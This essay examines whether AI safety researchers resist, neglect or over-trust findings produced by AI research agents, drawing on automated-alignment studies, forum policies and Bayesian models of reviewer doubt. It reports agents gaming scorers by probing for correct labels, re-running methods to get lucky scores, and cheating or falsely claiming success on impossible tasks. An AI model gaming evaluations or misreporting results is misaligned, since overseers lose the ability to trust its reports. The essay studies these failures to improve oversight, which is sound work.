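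Mistaken trust could also last longer in research than in software. Faulty code sometimes crashes or draws complaints from users, but a false finding may cause no visible failure while other people build on it. A laboratory that has spent months on a project because of a false finding can't undo that decision as easily as a developer can revert a code change.

Safety research will probably face the same shortage of reviewers as software development, because agents can produce reports faster than people can read them, as they already do with code. A research group with no prejudice against AI could therefore leave good findings unread and accept bad ones after a glance, and counting the findings it used would not reveal either mistake.

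## Are safety researchers likely to resist or underuse findings from AI agents?

Nobody has measured whether safety researchers use the findings of AI agents as readily as they should. The evidence on agents' work, and on how other professionals treat outside help, supports only a tentative answer. Safety researchers will probably accept results that they can easily test, especially from agents they direct themselves. They are more likely to overlook good results among too many others, or to trust results that are hard to check, than to reject results that are easy to test.

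### Training a strong model with a weak one

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples, and a larger, stronger model learns from those labels, mistakes included. The goal is for the strong model to do as well as it would have with correct labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

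gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. Recovering 0.23 of the gap would bring the strong model to about 65%, and recovering 0.97 would bring it to about 79%.

Those scores are real and come from a task about which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. The agents worked far more hours and could invent new methods. They could also submit answers for scoring without limit, so they could partly tune their methods to the test.

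Some agents cheated, using tricks the researchers had not predicted. One trick was to change a single answer and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. It adds that the problem was unusually easy to automate because it had one objective measure of success.

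The best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method", but according to the technical account, it had recovered only 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that recovered 0.97 would have worked.

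Wen and colleagues suspect that their technique for extracting information from the larger model was too simple. They also warn that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them. On this evidence, an engineer would have had good reason not to use the method.

### A contest with 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes tests on ten known faults of AI models, including deceiving users, telling them what they want to hear, and giving in to prompts designed to get around safety training. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The best methods reduced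 all ten faults, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not seen and to larger models.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

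Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their methods after each score and the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 5 points through luck alone, compared with about 2 points for the highest of four.

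They also caution that the 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that the results may not extend to open-ended research with no clear score. They did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The first version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

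### Did anyone use the findings?

Neither study measured whether researchers adopt agents' findings. The 28 researchers supplied ideas, but the experiment did not test whether they would use the methods that beat theirs. Wen and colleagues tried an agent's method in production training, but they had built the agents, so their interest is weak evidence of how another team would respond.

The same is true of another trial by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training.

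Even before coding agents took off in late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret the inner workings of other models, monitor their reasoning and spot attempted misuse, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. This suggests that researchers are unlikely to reject AI output altogether, at least at those companies. But using AI for a task that people have defined takes less trust than accepting an agent's conclusion about an open question.

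Companies' accounts of their own success are weak evidence. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model and said this help had saved researchers several weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, in which OpenAI describes the model and its tests, does not mention this.

Surveys of opinion do not show whether safety researchers will underuse findings from AI agents. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But a researcher can think automation is dangerous and still use an agent's bug report.

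David Africa's review for Kirgis and colleagues is the closest case of a safety researcher judging an agent's finding. He rejected the agent's paper but considered one of its results significant, which doesn't show that he would build on it.

Evidence on how readily AI companies use outside safety research would help, but it is thin too. Ford has described the AI safety field as insular, and a reader commenting on the article agreed that safety researchers "speak primarily to each other". Both are impressions, and they concern the whole field more than the companies.

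The agents in the August study drew on outside work, including published papers and public benchmarks. In one run on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, removing the literature review reduced the share of the safety gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Agents might therefore act as gatekeepers, bringing outside research into a company whose staff have no time to read it. But 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, built on one well-known line of research, so they might bring in little neglected work.

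### AI-written research on a safety forum

The rules of LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers publish informal work, are a small example of how part of the field treats AI-written research. In March 2026 the forum began requiring authors to use a labelled block for text that a language model had written or substantially edited. Software rejects posts that appear to contain too much unlabelled AI text.

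The moderators want posts to reflect what their authors believe. If someone asks an author why she is so confident in a claim, she should not have to admit that a model wrote the sentence and she doesn't really agree with it. The rule applies only to wording, so authors may include facts and arguments they developed with AI's help, without a label, if they write the text themselves. An agent's discovery can therefore appear unlabeled as long as a person explains it.

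But readers may discount the content of a labelled block too. Neel Nanda, who studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in the comments that he expected to read such a block as "high probability of slop". He said that AI had helped substantially with several of his widely read posts, and that labelling them as AI-written would have been destructive. The moderators replied that those posts would not need labels.

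Other readers disagreed about how much a label should matter. One said posts whose authors reported moderate AI involvement had never been worth the time. Another said Jan Kulveit's posts, which he writes with AI, had almost always been valuable. If both are right, discounting AI-assisted posts would be reasonable on average but unfair to some authors.

AI agents normally need a human sponsor to post on LessWrong. Under an earlier policy that still applies to them, a person must put substantial thought and time into the text and vouch for it. The one exception is for an agent that has information that isn't widely known and believes, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's future. The requirement keeps out a lot of bad work, but it also means the number of agents' findings on the forum depends on how many people are willing to spend hours on them.

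Liz Lemma, an automated research assistant that reads published papers and writes new ones, shows why moderators worry about volume. Its creator gave it two papers, one on advertising in chatbots and one on AI alignment, and received four complete papers about 30 minutes later, then listed 18 more on alignment topics such as debate between AI systems. The creator admitted that some assumptions were wrong and some conclusions did not follow, but argued that the papers had some expected value. The proposed remedy was for people or AI systems to vote on the papers and annotate the winners.

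A paper is worth reading only if its expected benefit exceeds the time needed to judge it. Suppose one in 50 AI-generated papers contains a result that would save a researcher 20 hours, and judging each paper takes an hour. Reading all 50 would take 50 hours to save 20, so even an unbiased researcher should ignore them. If a filter removed 80% of the bad papers and kept the good one, she could read the rest in about 11 hours, which would be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how researchers could miss a useful finding without being biased against AI.

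The forum's moderators have also been too trusting. They featured a post about solar storms whose author had used AI in the research, and a commenter later reported that an expert considered the post's plasma physics "mostly wrong". One moderator tentatively agreed that the post had more errors than desirable, but defended its main argument and thought critics were wrong to focus on the use of AI. The new rule might not have prevented this, because it does not require authors to label AI-assisted research that they write up in their own words.

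### Four possible outcomes

Researchers can fail to use an agent's sound finding because they reject it, never read it or cannot apply it. They can also trust an unsound one. The conditions in the table are inferences from the evidence on agents and on other professions.

| Outcome | What happens | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | A researcher considers the finding and discounts it because of its source | It would replace her own method or a skill she values, and testing it is expensive |
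| Neglect through volume | Nobody gives the finding serious attention | Agents produce reports faster than people can sort them, and no reliable score picks out the best |
| Inability to absorb | She wants to use the finding but cannot | It depends on a particular model or dataset, or she lacks the background to adapt it |
| Over-trust | She believes the finding more than its reliability justifies | She directed the agent, a deadline is close, and errors would be hard to notice |

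Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the agents had submitted proposals instead of test results, the researchers might have rejected several good ones. Those rejections would not necessarily have shown not-invented-here bias, since the researchers might have rejected the same proposals from a colleague. Agents can avoid some rejections by running the experiment before anyone has to judge whether the idea is promising.

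Neglect is easier to predict than resistance. In the August study, the agents proposed 1,601 methods across all runs. At 20 minutes each, reading about them all would take one person more than 13 working weeks. Chen and colleagues had the agents write a short paper on each method before seeing its results, and ranked the methods by score, so a reader could start with the highest-scoring ones. When research has no agreed score, a reader might choose by topic, title or who forwarded the report. Agents make the problem worse because they are cheap. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for each agent's model use and $150 an hour for the human researchers.

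The people who run the agents do not yet seem to have serious trouble absorbing their findings. Wen and colleagues found a few of the agents' ideas "alien", including one that chose training examples partly by how closely they clustered in the strong model's internal representation. Yet they spent far less time understanding and checking the solutions than coming up with them would have taken. They expect that ideas may become harder to verify if developers reward agents only for results. Cohen and Levinthal also argue that doing research helps people use other people's research, so researchers who leave all their experiments to agents could gradually lose the background they need to adapt the results.

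Trusting agents' findings too much could do the most damage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerously misaligned AI system is safe, even if the agents never try to deceive anyone. Researchers cannot measure the alignment of a very advanced system directly, so they have to judge how much weight indirect tests deserve, and errors in that judgement could go unnoticed. Overlooking a good training method loses time, but researchers who accept a false safety argument might approve the release of a dangerous system.

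### Reasons to expect resistance

Safety researchers may feel that agents threaten the part of the job they value most. NASA's scientists split over outsiders' solutions largely according to whether they saw themselves as solving problems or finding solutions. The August study could provoke a similar reaction. Agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, and Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need such guidance. A researcher who takes pride in choosing good problems has a personal reason to doubt that result. There is also a sound reason to doubt it, because it applies only to tasks with a clear score.

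Expertise is another reason to expect resistance. In earlier studies, national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and highly cited scientists were less willing than others to pursue AI-generated hypotheses, even when they rated them just as highly. Senior safety researchers may do the same. They also study how AI systems fail and mislead people, so they have more practice than most scientists at finding reasons to doubt an AI's output, though much of that doubt may be warranted.

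But people worried about a catastrophe may care more about preventing it than about who finds the solution. That would make many safety researchers more like the NASA staff who welcomed outsiders' answers. No survey has tested this, and people who sincerely hold this view can still defend their own methods.

### Reasons to expect acceptance or too much trust

If a safety researcher sees the work of an agent she directed as her own, the IKEA effect could make her overvalue its findings instead of discounting them. In the August study, starting from a human idea neither improved the agents' results nor made them noticeably worse. A laboratory could therefore let its researchers choose the starting points with little apparent harm to the results. Doing so might make the researchers more willing to use the findings, but also less critical of them. Forecasters were more willing to use an algorithm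 when they could adjust its output, but no one has tested whether choosing an agent's starting point has the same effect.

Without a shared standard for trusting AI to do safety research, a team under time pressure can also lower its own. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, thinks AI companies fear that humanity will be "left in the dust" unless they hand safety research to AI. The alignment researchers it interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether an AI system is trustworthy enough to do this research independently, and no agreement on what would be good enough.

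Researchers are also more likely to accept findings they can test easily, as in software development. If an agent claims that a training method makes a model less sycophantic, another team can run the method and measure the result. No simple test can settle a claim that a model has no hidden goals, so for years some teams could resist it while others trust it too much, perhaps within the same company.

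Acceptance may also depend on whose agents produced the finding. A researcher might trust her own company's agents and ignore a competitor's, although both run on similar models. The cost of duplicating outside work used to discourage this not-invented-here bias. In the April study, each agent cost about $22 an hour, including computing. At that price, a team could have its own agents try to reproduce a rival's result over a weekend. The duplication would waste less time and could serve as a check on the original. But *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that agents can share weights, training processes and data, so agents that agree may all be making the same mistake.

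## How can a safety team tell deserved doubt from bias, and correct the bias?

A safety team can doubt agents' findings without being biased. To check for bias, it has to estimate how much doubt the findings deserve, then see whether its members doubt them more or less than that.

### Five reasons for doubt

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, is about agents whose work is used in a safety assessment of a more capable AI system. The assessment estimates the probability that the system is not pursuing a hidden goal.

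Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in agents' work may be harder to find than errors in people's work. The last column of the table is an inference from their arguments.

| Reason | How errors escape notice | What it means for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Training for approval | Developers train agents on human ratings, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people miss | Finding no fault is weaker evidence than it would be for a colleague's paper |
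| Unfamiliar mistakes | An agent may give a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test | Checks designed for human errors may miss the problem |
| Correlated work | Agents share weights, training processes and data | Several agreeing reports may be worth little more than one |
| Volume | Reviewers hurry, and a large body of evidence can hide links between results | It matters how closely anyone has checked each report |
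| Arguments people cannot follow | A solution may depend on concepts that no human understands | Reading the argument provides almost no evidence |

These are mostly arguments rather than measurements of how often errors go undetected. Human researchers also write papers to please reviewers, so the difference may be one of degree. Bowkis and colleagues do cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Those rates come from tasks where the honest answer is "I could not do it", so they would be a poor guide to an agent's ordinary work.

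In most sciences, later research corrects mistakes. Physicists, for example, eventually gave up the aether, the medium they thought carried light. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers cannot rely on later correction, because a team that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

### Which findings are hardest to check?

How much doubt an agent deserves depends on the kind of research it is doing. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds by how people evaluate them.

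| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They check whether a clear measure improved | Making a model flatter users less often |
| "Normal science" | They judge whether an experiment was sound, interpret it and test rival explanations | Finding out what a part of a model does |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue, without a decisive experiment or proof | Describing how an AI system might become dangerous |

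The methods that agents developed for ten known faults belong mainly in the first row. A safety assessment belongs at least partly in the last row, because someone has to decide what many different experiments imply together. A researcher could therefore accept an agent's training method and reject the same agent's claim that the trained model is safe, without contradiction.

Carlsmith also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of what she knows about the professors who wrote it. Researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work, but may lack similar evidence about an agent. In that case, they can be justified in believing the colleague's report more than an identical one from the agent.

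One reply is that other sciences face similar difficulties. Carlsmith thinks experimental safety research is roughly as hard to evaluate as physics, biology or neuroscience, where people have a fairly good record of evaluating research. Companies also want to automate those sciences, so they have a strong incentive to solve the evaluation problem. Medical researchers have to judge early work on a disease years before anyone knows whether it will lead to a cure.

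This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses all of an agent's safety research as impossible to check. It is less reassuring about the final judgement that a very capable system is safe, and Carlsmith himself worries most about conceptual work. He suggests using agents first for research that people can test, including experiments on better ways to evaluate research that is harder to test.

### How much should a reviewer believe?

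Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate the warranted discount on a particular finding. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) states the rule in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

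Suppose an agent claims that a training method makes models less deceptive, and reports that the method passed a test. Before seeing the result, a reviewer gives the claim a 40% chance of being true, so the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If a pass is 20 times more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, the pass raises the odds to 13.3, which is a probability of 93%.

Another reviewer also starts at 40% but gives the test less weight because an agent ran it. She uses a likelihood ratio of 5 and ends at 77%. The table compares both reviewers' beliefs with what they would believe about a colleague's claim, assuming such claims deserve a starting probability of 60%.

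| Source and treatment of the evidence | Before the test | Likelihood ratio | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 60% | 20 | 97% |
| Agent, with the test at full weight | 40% | 20 | 93% |
| Agent, with the test at reduced weight | 40% | 5 | 77% |

The sceptical reviewer's source discount is 20 percentage points. If agents' claims are less likely to be true before testing, but their tests are as informative as a colleague's, 4 of those points are warranted and 16 are excess. If agents' tests are less informative, some or all of the 16 points are warranted too. Both reviewers apply Bayes' rule correctly, so we can't tell from the calculation alone which of them is right.

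What would justify cutting the likelihood ratio from 20 to 5? *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, explains how an unreliable witness weakens evidence. Let *p* be the chance of passing the test if the claim is true, and *q* the chance if it is false. Let *λ* be the probability that the agent reports a pass when the method failed, divided by the probability that it reports a pass when the method passed. The likelihood ratio of the agent's report is then:

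(*p* + *λ*(1 − *p*)) / (*q* + *λ*(1 − *q*))

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.04, a perfectly honest report has a likelihood ratio of 20. If *λ* is 0.02, the ratio falls to about 14 and the reviewer should be 90% confident in the claim. The sceptical reviewer would be right if a failed test were about 13% as likely as a passed one to be reported as a success (*λ* ≈ 0.13), because the ratio would then fall to 5.

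Chen and colleagues flagged cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. A reviewer should not use that figure as *λ*, because in 26 of the 39 cases the agent re-ran an unchanged method hoping to get a better score by chance, which is different from reporting a false result. The monitors may also have missed some cases.

Reviewers can also count the same doubt twice. If the 40% is the share of agents' past reports that held up, it already reflects the times when agents misreported their tests. Giving the new test less weight for the same reason would then be a mistake.

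Counting the same evidence twice causes the opposite error. If two agents run independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, the combined ratio is 400 and belief rises to 99.6%. If the agents would make exactly the same mistakes, the second agent's report adds nothing and belief should stay at 93%. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all depend on one unproven theory of how AI systems behave. Each paper might be reasonable, but a team that treated them as independent would be far too confident.

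### When is a finding good enough to use?

Two researchers can agree on how likely a finding is to be true and still disagree about using it. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) describes a simple rule for choosing between two actions when either could be a mistake. Applied here, a team should accept a finding when the odds that it is true are at least:

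cost of accepting a false finding / cost of rejecting a true one

| Decision (costs invented) | Cost ratio | Probability needed | Accept at 93%? | Accept at 77%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try a method in a small experiment | 0.5 | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| Base the next project on it | 4 | 80% | Yes | No |
| Rely on it to release a powerful model | 99 | 99% | No | No |

The sceptical reviewer's lower estimate changes only the decision about the next project, so counting small experiments or release decisions would not reveal her discount. Refusing to approve a release on the agent's evidence would not be a sign of bias, because a colleague's finding at 97% would not be enough either.

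The team should therefore ask reviewers separately how likely they think the finding is to be correct and how harmful they think a wrong decision would be. It can also postpone the decision and run another test, which is most useful when the result could move their confidence in the finding across the threshold for acting on it.

### Changing the label

A team could measure its own source discount by giving its members the label test that Leysen and colleagues gave AI reviewers. It would be worth copying their choice to have each version of a paper reviewed twice, which let them tell the effect of the label from ordinary inconsistency, and their simulation of which papers a conference would accept.

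Some AI reviewers gave significantly lower ratings to papers with an agent label. These reviewers rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the previously accepted papers when the label was added than when they reviewed the papers a second time without it. The effect could be much larger when reviewers were allowed to give fractional scores. One system's ratings then fell by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, and it rejected 77 percentage points more of the accepted papers because so many were just above the cut-off. A team that measured only average ratings could miss how many decisions the label changed.

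AI reviewers cannot replace people in this test. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) used them to separate the effect of an author's reputation from the quality of the paper, but their ratings correlated with human reviewers' ratings at only about 0.35. The AI reviewers read only the abstract and introduction, so they might do better with whole papers.

Rating work differently depending on its label is not necessarily unfair. Hahn and Harris (2014) point out that "bias" has many meanings in psychology and that some dictionary definitions have no negative connotation. A reviewer who always rates agents' work lower has a systematic tendency, but the label may give her real information about the work.

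Leysen and colleagues argue that reviewers shouldn't use that information to lower a score, for example by marking a paper down because a master's student collected the data. They think doubt should lead a reviewer to examine the evidence, code and data. Their argument is persuasive when the reviewer can make those checks, but she can't always tell whether an experiment took place.

A stronger test would use findings that the organizers already know to be sound or flawed. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents, and the methods for supervising them, on completed research that the agents have not seen. A team could test its own reviewers on the same kind of material, randomly labeling some findings as an agent's work. If the agent label made reviewers reject more sound findings without helping them catch more flawed ones, their extra doubt would do only harm.

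The organizers would have to tell reviewers that the same share of findings under each label was sound. Otherwise, a reviewer who sensibly relied on agents' past record would look biased. The test should also include flawed findings, because a reviewer who accepted everything would pass a test with only sound ones.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a related proposal to give safety researchers faulty AI output and see whether they notice. Its author now thinks the proposal mostly doesn't work in its current form. If a test contained only faulty output, someone who rejected everything would appear to be an excellent reviewer.

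Small teams may struggle to run any of these experiments. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power would take about 175 independent ratings under each label. Members of a small team may also recognize a colleague's project or an agent's writing style.

### Comparing scrutiny and use

A team can look for bias in its ordinary work by recording what reviewers ask of each finding. If a reviewer wants three replications of an agent's result but none of a colleague's similar result, she should be able to name a risk that explains the difference. Asking how many times the agent ran the method would be reasonable, given the re-runs that Chen and colleagues found.

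But equal scrutiny is not always correct. Agents can make unfamiliar mistakes, so checks that are enough for a colleague's work may be too weak for an agent's. Equal review time is also a poor measure of equal scrutiny if one report is twice as long as the other. It would be more sensible to apply the same basic checks to everyone, add checks for specific risks, and become more confident in a finding when it passes them. A reviewer who asks for more evidence and then ignores it isn't using the checks to learn whether the finding is true.

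The team could also compare how highly reviewers rate findings with how often they use them. If they use agents' findings less than equally rated findings from colleagues, something other than rated quality is affecting their choices. A similar comparison in the survey of AI-generated hypotheses showed that highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue ideas they rated just as highly.

This comparison misses bias that has already affected the ratings. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, authors who knew that an abstract was AI-written found it slightly less readable, which lowered their confidence that it would be accepted. The effect was marginal, but it shows how a label might change a judgement of quality. A team whose ratings were biased in this way would see low ratings and low use, and wrongly conclude that its members were being consistent. Ratings from people who do not know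 the source would help.

The comparison can also suggest bias where there is none, since a researcher may not have time to use a finding she rates highly. A team would learn more by asking her to choose between two findings that take equal effort to apply than by counting everything she used during the year.

### Replicating a random sample

A team could estimate how often findings hold up by replicating random samples of those it accepted, those it rejected and those it never read, from both agents and colleagues. The samples must be random because researchers left to choose will probably pick the most promising or suspicious findings.

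The results can mislead even when the replications are perfect. Suppose reviewers accurately estimate how likely each finding is to be true, and accept every finding that is at least 80% likely. Suppose also that colleagues' findings are mostly clear cases, while agents' findings are mostly close to the threshold.

| Source | Probability that accepted findings are true | Probability that rejected findings are true |
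|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 95% | 20% |
| Agents | 85% | 70% |

The reviewers applied the same threshold to findings from agents and from colleagues. Their decisions can still look prejudiced against agents, because most of the agents' rejected findings are true, or biased in the agents' favour, because the agents' accepted findings are less reliable than those of colleagues.

Before anyone tries to replicate a finding, the team can ask reviewers to write down the probability that it will hold up. Suppose the reviewers give a 70% chance to each finding in a set from colleagues and a set from AI agents. If 70% of the colleagues' findings hold up and 85% of the agents' do, the reviewers have underrated the agents' findings by 15 percentage points. If only 50% of the agents' findings hold up, the reviewers have trusted them too much.

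A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 8 of 20 rejected findings hold up, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 64%. By the time the team has replicated enough findings for a precise estimate, it may be using a newer model with a different error rate. The team could keep replicating a few findings at a time and give recent results more weight.

A failed replication doesn't always show that a finding is false, because the person repeating the work may lack know-how that the report left out. If agents do the replications, they may repeat the original mistake. Replication also can't directly settle a conceptual claim, such as whether a set of tests is enough to show that a powerful system is safe. For those claims, the team can only test parts of the argument or measure how well its reviewers judge similar questions with known answers.

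### Matching the remedy to the cause

The team needs better evidence if reviewers have good reason to doubt a finding, but if the reviewers are biased, it needs to change how they judge findings or what they gain from using them. The table lists possible remedies for cases where the findings come from agents. None appears to have been tested for its effect on whether safety researchers use agents' work.

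| Cause of low use | Possible remedy | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readers suspect that the agent invented its explanation after seeing the results | Write down the method first | Chen and colleagues required this but did not measure its effect on trust |
| The method may work only on tests the agent used | Test it on a benchmark the agent has not seen | For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model |
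| Nobody picks out the useful reports | Name a gatekeeper | Studies of R&D groups give mixed support, and formal appointments have often failed |
| Researchers resist results they cannot influence | Let them adjust the output | Randomized experiments support this for forecasts |
| Checking takes time from other work | Set aside time for replication | No direct test |
| Researchers get less credit for using an agent's finding | Give equal credit for good use of any source | Mostly company examples |

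Before each experiment, Chen and colleagues' agents had to write a short paper that explained the motivation, cited at least five references, and described the training method and data. Nobody could change a paper after seeing the score. An AI monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed or if the paper left out an important detail.

This helps readers understand a method and gives them some protection against explanations invented afterwards. It does not stop an agent from trying 150 methods and highlighting the luckiest, so the team should report the number of attempts and rerun the chosen method on a test that wasn't used to choose it.

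Chen and colleagues had to take this precaution even with their held-out benchmark, because a held-out test loses some of its value each time someone uses it to make a choice. They had used the benchmark results to choose which methods to study further, so it was no longer a completely independent test of those methods. They then ran separate audits, in which an AI system held conversations with the model, and did not use the audit results to choose the methods.

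A gatekeeper for agents' reports could pass on the most useful ones and read a random sample of the rest. A second person could read the same sample to catch good work that the gatekeeper had dismissed unfairly.

AI reviewers could help sort deserved doubt from bias. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Of the top-rated human reviewer's criticisms, 92.3% were correct. The three AI reviewers scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on correctness, but their criticisms were more significant. A gatekeeper could use AI reviewers' criticisms to decide what to check, but should not reject a paper over an objection nobody has verified.

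If researchers can choose the extra checks on an agent's finding, they might choose only checks that favour a finding they already like, so the team should make some standard tests mandatory. It should also fund replications by people or by agents built on a different model.

Researchers should get credit for showing that an agent's finding is false as well as for using a sound one.

A team that accepts more findings from AI agents is not necessarily less biased. Suppose 40 of 100 findings are true, and a team accepts 20 of the true ones and 3 of the 60 false ones. Its managers encourage everyone to be more open to AI, and it now accepts 32 true findings and 15 false ones. That is 12 more of each, and the share of accepted findings that are false has risen from 13% to 32%. If accepting a false finding does four times as much harm as missing a true one, the team is worse off. Better tests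 could let it accept the 12 extra true findings without the 12 extra false ones.
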